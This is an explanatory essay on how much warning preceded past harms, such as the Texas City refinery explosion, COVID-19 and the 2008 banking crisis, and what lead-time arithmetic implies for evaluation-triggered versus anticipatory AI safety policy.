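# How much warning came before technological harms, and what it implies for AI safety policy

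## What counts as a warning and how lead time is measured

Early warning is the practice of watching for changes that come before a harm, so that people can act before it arrives. Weather services, central banks, public health agencies and chemical plants all do some form of it. Inquiries after a disaster often find that something measurable had changed beforehand, but such a change is useful as a warning only if it comes early enough for people to put protection in place. A vaccine, a flood wall or a new aircraft part takes months or years to produce.

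Proposals for governing artificial intelligence also differ over timing. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and developers often run one before release. An evaluation-triggered policy starts safeguards or restrictions when a test result or an incident crosses a set level. An anticipatory policy prepares or imposes them before tests or incidents have shown the danger. Which policy can work depends partly on how much time a bad result would leave to respond, and most of the evidence on that comes from older technologies.

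### From signal to harm

An indicator is an observable quantity or kind of event that people expect to change before a harm occurs, such as a river's level or the number of unexplained pneumonia cases. The available signal is the point at which an indicator first crossed a level detectable with the tools of the time. The recognised signal, which often comes later, is the point at which people who could act, or alert those who could, understood the signal as a warning. Harm onset is the date when the harm is counted as starting. It needs a stated criterion, because the first death and the hundredth can be weeks apart.

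Lead time, L, runs from the available signal to harm onset. D is the delay in recognising the signal and deciding to act on it. Response time, R, is how long it then takes to put an effective protective measure in place. What remains is the usable margin:

M = L − D − R

If M is negative, the warning came too late.

Suppose that nitrate in a town's wells passes a level that the water board's laboratory can detect, and the first residents fall ill ten years later. The laboratory files its readings for four years before an engineer recognizes them as a warning. The board takes another year to approve a treatment plant, which takes six years to build. L is 10, D is 5 and R is 6, so M is minus 1, meaning the plant opens a year after the first illness. If the board had already had a finished design, it might have built the plant in four years, for a margin of plus 1. It could have delivered bottled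 water within a week, for a margin of almost five years. R and M can therefore differ between measures against the same hazard.

Disputes about when the signal became available don't affect M, because L and D both start at that date. Moving the date back two years adds two years to each, so critics can blame an institution for a longer delay. It also adds two years to L − R, the margin the institution would have had if it had decided at once. L is known only after the harm has happened, so anyone planning ahead has to estimate it.

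Flood engineers use similar arithmetic. The US Army Corps of Engineers' 1996 guidance, *ETL 1110-2-540*, defines actual warning time as the maximum potential warning time minus the time spent on recognition and reaction. *TP 131*, a paper on the hydrology of flood warning, counts from the first indication of rain. A warning system cannot change when the rain starts, so Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004), in *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System*, trace its benefit to time saved in collecting data, identifying the threat, notifying people and deciding what to do. Sorensen (2015) treats the decision to issue a warning, the spread of that warning and the start of protective action as separate steps. In the terms above, the last two belong to R because they follow the decision.

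Some of D is useful, because a forecaster who watches a storm for longer can better judge whether a flood is coming, but this leaves less time to warn people. The US Army Corps of Engineers suggests observing for about 15 to 25 percent of a watershed's time of concentration (roughly the time runoff takes to reach the outlet from the farthest point). The Corps notes that a forecast made today of a flood tomorrow on a small stream would be timely but most likely not very accurate.

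### One disaster, several starting dates

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. Operators had overfilled a column, petrol escaped from the top of a tower, and the resulting vapour cloud reached an ignition source. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, writing in Risk&Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010), reports that six years earlier BP had ordered a 25 percent cut in operating costs, which the site could meet only by cutting maintenance, training and safety staff. He adds that the same tower had released vapour at or near ground level six times in the ten years before the explosion.

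The cost cutting was a slow build-up, in which conditions worsen gradually and no single day stands out. The six releases were precursors, which are earlier, less harmful events that share part of a later accident's chain of failures. Any of them could have exploded if there had been an ignition source nearby. The overflow on the day of the accident was the first visible stage of the harm. The lead time at Texas City was therefore six years, up to ten years, or only the interval between overflow and ignition, depending on which of these counts as the warning.

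Each of these answers is defensible, but they support different lessons. A budget cut gives long notice of trouble in general but doesn't identify a particular tower. A vapour release identifies the tower, and it came early enough for BP to install automatic cutouts or convert the tower to a flare, either of which Hopkins thinks would have prevented the accident. By the time the column overflowed, the danger was certain, but almost nothing could be done except get people away. Comparisons between fields go wrong when they mix these starting points. If warning of a financial crisis is counted from the start of a credit boom, and warning of a pandemic from the first patients in hospital, bankers will seem to have had far more warning than doctors, and much of the difference will come from the choice of dates.

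Precursors pose a further difficulty because organisations decide what to record as one. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* describes long-running programmes for collecting them at US nuclear and aviation bodies. But Carl Macrae, in the same issue of Risk&Regulation, observes that airline staff now report events that are far from causing a crash, such as several flights with similar call signs leaving one airport at about the same time. The more broadly an organisation defines a precursor, the more of them an investigator will find in its files after an accident. For this reason, an event counts as a precursor here only if it shares part of the chain of failures that led to the accident.

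Writers on AI risk often use a different vocabulary. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects the main terms and notes that people use them inconsistently. A "warning shot" is a global catastrophe that raises concern about future ones, a "fire alarm" creates common knowledge that it is time to act, and a "warning sign" is any event that increases concern about an existential risk. All three terms define a warning by its effect on opinion. They cannot be used to measure lead time, because a signal that everyone ignored would not count as a warning.

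### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Lead times are measured by people who already know the outcome. The classic example is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In her 1962 history, *Pearl Harbor*, Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished the signals that pointed to the attack from the noise around them, which pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. American intelligence had an unusually full picture of Japan but, as the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* relates, no person or agency had all the signals at any one moment. The few officials who read the decrypted Japanese messages saw them only briefly. There had also been alerts in June, July and October of that year. None of the last-minute estimates of Japanese targets included Pearl Harbor.

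In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl disputes the idea that good warnings of Pearl Harbor existed but got lost. He thinks the Americans lacked both precise tactical intelligence and leaders receptive to it. According to the Air University Press review of the book, the most convincing evidence for this is the comparison with the Battle of Midway, where specific information on Japanese plans reached commanders who believed it. For measuring lead time, the dispute is largely about which event the signals warned of. By the end of November there were plenty of signs that Japan would soon attack somewhere, but few that it would attack Hawaii on 7 December, and a lead time measured from those few would be very short.

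The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the experiments that followed, which first appeared in 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of the four were given a false one.

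In one version, the uninformed students gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent in the uninformed group. Fischhoff ran six versions with four outcomes each. In all 24 comparisons, readers told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than uninformed readers did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The relative increase tended to be largest for outcomes that uninformed readers had thought unlikely, and most disasters are outcomes of that kind.

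Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. Readers who did not know it rated the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses at 4.28 on a seven-point scale of relevance. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A historian who picks the early warning out of a thick file makes the same kind of judgment. Trying to disregard the outcome helped little. The average inflation was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and 8.7 when he asked them to guess the answers of other students who did not know it.

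Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. The 1975 percentages are therefore a poor basis for correcting anyone's estimates. The bias is still worth guarding against, because everyone who dates a past warning already knows the outcome, as the informed groups did.

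Choosing cases because they ended in harm distorts the record of warnings, even when each warning is dated carefully. The sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that accident investigators examine systems that failed but not systems with the same characteristics that didn't fail. Rodney Ledward was a British doctor whose substandard work left many patients with surgical complications. Mary Dixon-Woods, Justin Waring and Charles Bosk report in Risk&Regulation that indicators drawn from hospital statistics flagged Ledward in three of five consecutive years, but also flagged eight other consultants in a sample of 143. Being an outlier is not in itself evidence of poor work. An inquiry into Ledward alone would have found what looked like a clear missed warning, without coming across the other eight consultants. Counting false alarms, and harms that early action averted, requires the whole set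 of cases.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave the best-known account of slowly developing disasters in *Man-made Disasters* (1978). The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes his sequence, which begins with accepted beliefs about hazards and the precautions that go with them. During an "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people fail to notice or misunderstand them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap in the defences, the disaster follows, and after the rescue the organisation revises its beliefs. Turner studied public inquiry reports and found recurring reasons why people missed or misunderstood these events: rigid assumptions, a "decoy" problem that distracted from a bigger one, disregard for outsiders' complaints, out-of-date rules, and reluctance to fear the worst.

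*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) builds on Perrow's work to object that an investigator can find an incubation period for any disaster. Complex systems produce stuck valves, blown fuses and obscured warning lights all the time. Occasionally a few such faults combine by a coincidence that nobody could have predicted. An investigator can trace each of the faults afterwards, but their significance is "an artifact of hindsight".

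Downer adds accidents that come from reasonable but mistaken beliefs. In 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant died. Engineers knew that the skin of some early 737s cracked, but they had reason to think that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch and that any rupture would stay small. One could start the incubation period at the first crack, although given what people knew then, it was a matter for routine inspection.

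Turner confined incubation to events that people had not perceived or had misperceived, and he warned against using hindsight to judge decision-makers too harshly. Incubation can begin long before anyone could have noticed anything, so its length is not a lead time. Popular versions of the theory omit Turner's caution. Aerossurance's *Disasters and Crises*, a consultancy's list of lessons, opens with the claim that early warning signs precede all disasters. Without a prior rule for what counts as a sign, no disaster could refute that claim. Lauder, in a book on Turner's theory, treats it as an open question whether anyone could have identified the relevant factors without hindsight. Turner's concept is a good guide to where organisations fail to see danger, but it doesn't provide a date from which to measure lead time.

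### The dating rule

Each case history therefore includes the indicator, who could have seen it at the time, and the criterion for when the harm began. If the starting date is disputed, it gives a range of dates and the lead time calculated from each end.

For Texas City, the indicator would be a release of vapour from that tower at or near ground level. Operators saw these releases and responded, shutting the unit down in two cases and calling firefighters on four occasions. Harm onset is the first death, in March 2005, so the lead time is at most ten years. The cost cut does not count as an indicator because it did not point to this harm in particular. Recognition is harder to date. The operators clearly understood on the day that each release was dangerous, but none of the investigations questioned the design that kept producing them, and after the explosion investigators had to piece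 the history together from scattered sources. By the definition above, the signal was recognised when the operators responded, but D had not ended when the tower overflowed because nobody had decided to change the design.

Fischhoff's students could not disregard a known outcome even when he asked them to, and historians who try are unlikely to do better. The date of recognition therefore has to rest on evidence from before the harm, such as a memo, an alert or a shutdown. A witness's recollection that first appears at the inquiry can support that evidence but cannot replace it.

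## COVID-19 and the detection of outbreaks

A pandemic belongs among these cases, whatever the disputed origin of the virus, because infections grow exponentially from a small start and doctors can measure them early. For COVID-19, the indicator is a cluster of pneumonia patients who did not respond to the usual treatments. Hospital doctors in Wuhan, China, and the laboratories that tested the patients' samples could see it. We count harm as starting at a country's hundredth reported death, a criterion that works both for China and for countries the virus reached later.

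### The first weeks in Wuhan

Nobody observed the first infection, so researchers infer its date from early cases and virus genomes. *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province* (Pekar, Worobey and colleagues, 2021) combined simulated epidemics with a molecular clock, which uses mutation rates to date the common ancestor of sampled viruses. It placed the first infection between mid-October and mid-November 2019. Pekar's team later updated the case dates, removed sequencing errors and moved the estimate to between late October and early December, according to *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024). That paper's own model, fitted to 3,072 early cases, gives a median of 28 November and a range from 2 November to 9 December.

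Doctors had nothing to notice when the virus first began to spread. In the simulations by Pekar and colleagues, it had infected a median of four people by 17 November and nine by 1 December, and hospital admissions did not rise until mid- to late December. About 70 percent of the simulated outbreaks died out on their own, typically after a single infection, so an alarm at the first infection would usually have been false. False alarms waste resources. In 1976 the United States vaccinated millions of people against a swine flu that never spread.

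The earliest patient in the data of Jijón and colleagues fell ill on 10 December. The Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of COVID-19’s first weeks in Wuhan* (2021), which draws on research by the biologist Michael Worobey, describes what followed. On 18 December an emergency doctor at the Central Hospital of Wuhan treated a deliveryman from the Huanan market, where traders sold live animals. Antibiotics and anti-influenza drugs did not clear his lungs. On 24 December a sample of his lung fluid went to a genomics company in Guangzhou, which two days later identified a new coronavirus related to the one that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). SARS had spread to 29 countries and territories in 2003.

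The company had a nearly complete genome by 27 December, when it informed the hospital. On the same day Zhang Jixian, a respiratory physician at another Wuhan hospital, reported four patients with similar lung scans. Three were a couple and their son, and the fourth worked at the market. The son had no symptoms of pneumonia. Hospital administrators told the district disease control centre that they had found a new and probably contagious viral disease.

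The earliest date for an available signal is 18 December, when one patient did not respond to treatment. A more secure date is 27 December, when one hospital had a cluster of cases and another had a laboratory result. Recognition also dates from 27 December, since Zhang's report and the administrators' warning both came before the harm.

On 30 December the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals urgent notices about the cases. Word leaked within minutes and reached the head of China's national disease control centre, who informed the National Health Commission. That evening several doctors, including Li Wenliang, privately passed a laboratory result to friends and colleagues so they could protect themselves. According to Caixin Global's *How early signs of a SARS-like virus were spotted, spread and throttled* (2020), the authorities later punished Li and others for "spreading rumors".

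The first international alert was ProMED-mail's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), a post on a disease-reporting network run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases. It is time-stamped 23:59 on 30 December but quotes Chinese news reports from the 31st. The moderator, who had worked on the SARS posts, thought the social media activity was "very reminiscent" of the rumours during that outbreak.

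The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the cases on 31 December by three routes, all of which depended on public information. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of an international review, lists an inquiry from Taiwan's disease control centre, the ProMED post, and a public bulletin from Wuhan describing 27 cases, which WHO's office in China noticed.

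### From the alert to the emergency declaration

On 3 January 2020 China's National Health Commission forbade the release of genomic data. WHO alerted all governments to the outbreak on 5 January. A Shanghai virologist defied the Commission's order by publishing the virus's genome on 11 January, 15 days after a company in Guangzhou had a nearly complete sequence. Laboratories elsewhere needed the genome to design tests. WHO published a first testing protocol on 13 January, the day Thailand reported the first case outside China.

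It took longer to establish whether the virus spread between people. WHO's timeline (2020) records that on 14 January its officials told a press briefing that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible", while a WHO tweet relayed the Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" for it. Chinese experts confirmed such transmission on national television on 20 January, and the authorities locked down Wuhan three days later. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reports 830 cases and 25 deaths by then, but its companion narrative, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives 581 and 17.

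On 22 and 23 January, a WHO committee of 15 experts met to consider whether the outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern, then the highest level of alert in international health law. The committee split evenly, and several members thought they had too little information for a decision that allowed only yes or no. It met again on 30 January and advised that the outbreak now qualified, and WHO's Director-General declared the emergency that day. By then, 18 countries outside China had reported a total of 98 cases and no deaths.

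### Lead times for China and the United Kingdom

China had reported 25 deaths by 23 January and 170 by 30 January, so the hundredth death came between those dates. The lead time before that death was 27 to 34 days counted from 27 December, or 36 to 43 days counted from the single patient of 18 December.

The signal available to the United Kingdom was the public news of 31 December. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* (Su and Han, 2020) gives a British total of 759 deaths on 28 March. If deaths had been doubling roughly every four days, as infections had in Wuhan, the total passed 100 around 16 March. The lead time was then about 76 days, more than twice China's when both are counted from 31 December. If only the emergency declaration of 30 January counts as a warning, Britain still had about 46 days.

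Both countries locked down after the usable warning had run out. People who die of COVID-19 usually do so about three weeks after infection, so R for a lockdown, measured by its effect on deaths, is about 21 days. China took 27 days from the signal to the Wuhan lockdown, which gives a usable margin of between minus 21 and minus 14 days. Britain ordered its lockdown on 23 March, 83 days after the signal, for a margin of about minus 28 days. A British lockdown ordered on 30 January would have had a margin of 25 days, and one ordered on 24 February would have had a margin of zero. A later lockdown could still save many lives, but it could not prevent the first hundred deaths.

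Other measures had very different response times. By 1 January Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen incoming travellers. Protective equipment took much longer to obtain. In early February WHO's Director-General warned of delays of four to six months in the supply of face masks and protective suits, longer than Britain's lead time. In April public health experts thought a vaccine was at least 12 to 18 months away. Even a country that first ordered masks or began vaccine research on 31 December could not have received the masks or developed a vaccine in time for the first wave.

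### What a delay of two weeks costs

If infections double every T days, then after t days an initial number N₀ has grown to

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

The epidemics simulated by Pekar and colleagues had a median doubling time of 4.1 days, which matched the trend in Wuhan before control measures. At that rate, infections double about 3.4 times in two weeks (14 ÷ 4.1) and multiply by almost 11. Wuhan had an estimated 1,000 infections at the start of January, so two weeks of unchecked growth would have raised the total to about 10,700. Doubling times ranged from 2.7 to 6.7 days across the simulations, so infections could have multiplied by anything from 4 to 36 in two weeks.

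A delay of a given length multiplies infections by the same factor whenever it occurs, so a later delay adds more infections. Losing two weeks adds about 100 infections if there are ten at the start, and nearly 100,000 if there are 10,000. Confirmed cases gave officials a poor idea of how many people were infected, since Jijón and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of infections up to mid-January were ever recorded as cases.

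Several modelling studies have estimated what earlier action would have achieved in the first wave. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* compared the observed growth in England's laboratory-confirmed cases and deaths from 3 March to 1 June 2020 with the growth expected if social distancing and lockdown had begun one or two weeks earlier. Starting one week earlier would have cut cases by 74 percent and deaths by about 34,000, and could have shortened full lockdown from 69 days to 35. Starting two weeks earlier would have cut cases by 93 percent. This is consistent with the doubling formula, since one week leaves 26 percent of the cases and a second week leaves about 26 percent of those.

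A second model of England, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, gives a smaller benefit from locking down earlier. It estimates that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), and that a lockdown one week later would have raised them to 132,800. For Italy, *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation* estimates that locking down one week earlier would have avoided 12,800 deaths, or 44 percent.

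All of these studies simulate events that did not happen, and they assume that people would have complied as readily when fewer of their neighbours were ill. The estimates of lives saved in England, 23,000 and 34,000, show how much the result depends on the model. The second English study also found that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the autumn measures had come earlier too. Still, the models agree that acting one week earlier would have made a large difference, and Britain had about eleven weeks of warning.

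### February 2020

The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". When the WHO committee recommended the emergency declaration, it said countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of countries then put comprehensive measures in place. Many others waited until March, when cases were widespread or hospitals were filling up.

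According to the Panel, governments waited because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting looked cheaper than acting while the consequences remained uncertain. In its review of 28 countries, those that recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively did much better than those that waited. Published scores of national preparedness, including an index that ranked the United States first, had not predicted which countries would respond this way.

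The Panel acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight, and Fischhoff's experiments give reason to take that admission seriously. But much of the evidence for its verdict dates from the outbreak itself. On 4 February WHO's Director-General told member states that they had a "window of opportunity", with 176 cases outside China. By then Wuhan had been under lockdown for 12 days and four other countries had evidence of person-to-person transmission. The case against governments is weaker for early January, when officials knew of a few dozen pneumonia patients and had no confirmation that the disease was contagious.

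For that earlier period, the Panel proposed that the default should instead be to assume that a new respiratory pathogen spreads between people unless the evidence specifically shows otherwise. Applying this rule from WHO's alert of 5 January would have meant assuming such spread 15 days before it was confirmed on 20 January. The rule would also produce more false alarms, because many new infections that jump from animals to people never spread far.

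### How quickly outbreaks usually come to light

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) provides a baseline for the detection of the Wuhan outbreak. It covers 347 outbreaks from WHO's Disease Outbreak News and uses reports from ProMED and two similar systems to date each stage, counting from the first known symptoms or medical visit. The following comparison with COVID-19 uses roughly the same definitions.

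| Milestone | Median in Kluberg and colleagues | COVID-19, counted from 10 December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 days | 16 days at most (26 December) |
| Public communication | 32 days | 21 days (31 December) |
| Laboratory confirmation | 36 days | 16 days (26 December) |
| WHO verification, dated by its first outbreak notice | 49 days | 26 days (5 January) |

COVID-19 came to light faster than the typical outbreak at every stage, but its detection was still too slow. It came to light more slowly than the typical outbreak in its own region, the Western Pacific, where the medians were 5 days to discovery and 19 days to public communication, and in South-East Asia, where they were 13 and 15 days. In Africa, the medians were 27 and 43 days.

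All these figures are delays, counted from when the first patient falls ill. A median of 20 days to discovery means that an outbreak had typically been spreading for 20 days before anyone identified it. Some of those days pass before there is any signal to notice and the rest count toward D, but the disease spreads throughout. At Wuhan's pace, infections would grow more than sevenfold in the 12 days between the medians for discovery and public communication. Many of the outbreaks in the sample would not grow that fast, however, since 93 of them were cholera and only three were SARS. The sample also leaves out any outbreak that never appeared in WHO's bulletin.

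Kluberg and colleagues found that the time to discover an outbreak fell by 5.5 percent a year, while the time to communicate it to the public fell by only 2.5 percent. They note that communication also depends on whether authorities are willing to expose an outbreak. Unofficial sources may report outbreaks sooner. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) compared 266 outbreaks and found that the first public report took a median of 23 days when it came from an unofficial source and 33 days when it came from a government, though the difference was not statistically significant.

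More recent African data show the same split. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) covers 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. The median time was 8 days from first case to detection and 3 days from detection to notifying WHO. Between 2017 and 2019, the time to detection fell from 14 days to 4, while the time to notification rose from 1 day to 4. More than a third of the outbreaks lacked the dates needed to measure detection, so the improvement may partly reflect which countries kept good records.

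The threshold for declaring an outbreak made a large difference to how quickly outbreaks were detected. The median detection time was 2 days for outbreaks spread by food or water, most of them cholera, and 28 days for outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases. Impouma and colleagues suggest that this is partly because one confirmed case of cholera counts as an outbreak, whereas most vaccine-preventable diseases require several cases over a period of time.

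Many health agencies now work towards a target known as 7-1-7: seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible health authorities, and seven days to complete the first response measures. The African figures count an outbreak as detected on the day national authorities learned of it, so they can be roughly compared with the target's first two stages, which total eight days. The median was also eight days, so about half of the outbreaks with usable dates met that part of the target. At Wuhan's doubling time, an outbreak that took the full 15 days would still grow almost thirteenfold between the first case and the end of the initial response.

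### Warnings that came years earlier

SARS showed in 2003 that a new coronavirus could spread internationally. It infected 8,096 people and killed 774 in about six months. Health workers could contain it because patients did not pass on the virus until several days after symptoms appeared. Experts understood at the time that a similar virus would be much more dangerous if people without symptoms could spread it. Virologists later found relatives of the SARS virus in bats, including some that could infect human cells.

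These signals came up to 16 years before COVID-19 but did not show when an outbreak would happen, so a government could not have used them to decide when to close schools or restrict travel. They were better suited to planning measures that take years to build and remain useful whenever an outbreak comes.

Some of those measures existed by 2019. East and South-East Asian governments had set up clear command structures after SARS, and several adapted them quickly to the new virus. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, founded in 2017 after the West African Ebola epidemic, sponsored early vaccine candidates from 20 January 2020, when fewer than 600 cases were known worldwide. R for vaccines was long, but it would have been longer if scientists had not done part of the work beforehand.

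Elsewhere the preparation was missing or did not work. There was still no SARS vaccine when ProMED issued its alert. Countries had run down the stockpiles they built after the 2009 influenza pandemic. The Independent Panel counted 16 reports by high-level panels and commissions since 2009. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations in those reports. China had a surveillance system for pneumonia of unknown cause, but few clinicians knew about it. According to *Dissecting the early #COVID-19 cases in Wuhan*, research from 2019 had found that doctors reported none of 335 eligible cases.

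### The International Health Regulations

The main legal response to SARS was a revision of the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how states report outbreaks. The revision took effect in June 2007 and required states to assess urgent events within 48 hours of learning of them at national level, then notify WHO of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of that assessment. Kluberg and colleagues found that outbreaks were discovered much faster after June 2007 than before. But when they split the data at other years, the largest improvement appeared at 2005, two years before the rules applied, so the revision may not have been the cause.

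Stricter compliance with reporting deadlines would have saved little time at the start of the outbreak in Wuhan. If the hospital's report of 27 December had reached Beijing that day and officials had taken the full 72 hours allowed, WHO would have heard on 30 December, one day earlier than it did. Fuller information would have helped more, since WHO did not receive a more complete list of cases until 16 January. Most of the delay came later, between the first alert and governments' decisions.

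WHO member states agreed amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, which came into force in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. The amendments add a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing emergency declaration, for diseases that spread widely and threaten to overwhelm health systems. They do not add an intermediate warning below that declaration, which the divided committee lacked in January 2020. WHO's recommendations after a declaration also remain non-binding, as they were when most governments took little action in February 2020.

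## The 2008 banking crisis and credit indicators

Since 2010 bank regulators have had a graded warning indicator of the kind that WHO's committee lacked in January 2020. It compares a country's debts with the size of its economy, and the higher the reading, the stronger the suggested response. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, developed the indicator from records of past banking crises. Much of the evidence behind it was available before the 2008 crisis, but regulators had not yet tied any response to that evidence.

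### How the credit-to-GDP gap works

Suppose households and non-financial companies in a country owe 150 billion dollars and annual output (GDP) is 100 billion. The credit-to-GDP ratio is then 150 percent. A high ratio is not alarming in itself, because the ratio tends to rise over decades as the financial system develops. The regulator therefore estimates a long-run trend, say 144 percent, and subtracts it from the ratio to get the credit-to-GDP gap, here 6 percentage points. A gap of 6 turns the warning signal on if the regulator's threshold is 2, but not if it is 10.

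Most of the difficulty lies in the trend. The BIS method uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which chooses the trend τ for an observed ratio y by minimising

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend changes slope. A larger λ produces a smoother line. Economists set λ to 1,600 when they study ordinary business cycles in quarterly data. The BIS uses 400,000 because it assumes credit cycles last about four times as long (1,600 × 4⁴ is roughly 400,000). It also uses a one-sided filter, so the trend for 2005 depends only on figures up to 2005.

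### Scoring a warning over three years

The best-known test of the gap, *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013), covers 39 economies and 33 crises, with data from 1970 at the earliest. In each period the signal is on if the gap exceeds the threshold and off otherwise. An "on" signal counts as right if a crisis begins within the next three years, and an "off" signal counts as right if none does. The noise-to-signal ratio is the rate of false signals divided by the share of crises predicted, so multiplying the published ratio by the published share gives the rate of false signals, shown in the last column below.

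| Threshold (percentage points) | Crises predicted | Noise-to-signal ratio | Implied rate of false signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | 35% |
| 6 | 82% | 33% | 27% |
| 8 | 79% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 70% | 22% | 15% |

At a threshold of 2, the gap gave warning of 30 of the 33 crises, but it also gave a false alarm about 44 percent of the time when no crisis was coming. Raising the threshold to 10 cut the false alarm rate to 15 percent but missed seven more crises. Statistics alone can't determine the best threshold, because the choice also depends on how harmful a missed crisis is compared with an unnecessary precaution.

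These figures count credit from all lenders. When Drehmann counted only bank loans, a threshold of 10 picked up just 48 percent of crises. In Britain, much of the lending before 2008 came from outside the banks, so the broader gap rose from the early 2000s while the bank-only gap showed no large build-up.

The credit gap crossed the threshold four or more years before each of Britain's last two crises. Because of its three-year limit, Drehmann's method counts those early signals as errors, even though a crisis followed. The limit has a practical reason. Drehmann and Yetman (2021) point out in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* that precautions cost money and that imposing them too soon can undermine support for them. But a false alarm on a three-year horizon can be a correct warning on a five-year one, so a false-alarm rate means little unless the period is stated.

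Germany had both a false alarm and a missed crisis. Its credit gap was high around 2000 and no crisis followed, although Drehmann thought its banks were strained enough to justify extra capital. In 2007 and 2008 its banks suffered a crisis, mostly because of losses in the United States and Ireland that could not have shown up in German credit figures.

It is too early to judge the latest warnings, such as the Bank of England's statement in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

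### Credit growth combined with rising prices

Fast borrowing is more dangerous when the prices of the assets it pays for are also rising fast. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) measured this combination in 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They placed a country in a "red zone" if its debt growth over three years was in the top fifth of the sample and its asset-price growth was in the top third. For household debt, the threshold was a rise of more than 7.6 percent of GDP, and the asset was housing. For company debt, the asset was shares.

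After such a combination, a crisis began within three years about 40 percent of the time, against roughly 7 percent in normal times. The chance of a crisis within one year was only 13 percent for the business red zone and 14 percent for the household one, but within three years it was 45 and 37 percent. Debt growth was a much weaker guide without prices, since a one-standard-deviation increase raised the three-year risk by only about 5 percentage points.

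Most red-zone cases were still false alarms, since only 40 percent were followed by a crisis within three years. The red zone also missed 36 percent of the crises in the sample. Greenwood and colleagues nevertheless conclude that never acting in advance makes sense only if false alarms are extremely costly relative to missed crises. Arithmetic supports their conclusion. At a 40 percent risk, a precaution that would prevent the crisis is worth taking if the crisis would cost more than 2.5 times as much as the precaution. If the precaution would only halve the damage, the crisis would have to cost more than five times as much.

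The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Based on this and on how many other countries were in the red zone, Greenwood and colleagues estimated the probability of an American crisis within three years at 31 percent in 2002 and 51 percent in 2006. An official in 2002 could not have calculated these exact numbers, because the model uses data that include the 2008 crisis, but the general result holds when the analysis stops before 2008. In 2002, Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the BIS also published evidence from 34 countries that rapid growth in credit and asset prices predicted banking crises. The end of 2002 is therefore a reasonable date for when the warning signal became available.

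### From the housing boom to Lehman Brothers

This section dates the onset of harm to 15 September 2008, when the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Some harm came earlier, and the chronology that Greenwood and colleagues use dates the American crisis to 2007. The alternative onset is 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. The lead time from the end of 2002 was four years and seven months to this first market stress and five years and eight months to Lehman's failure.

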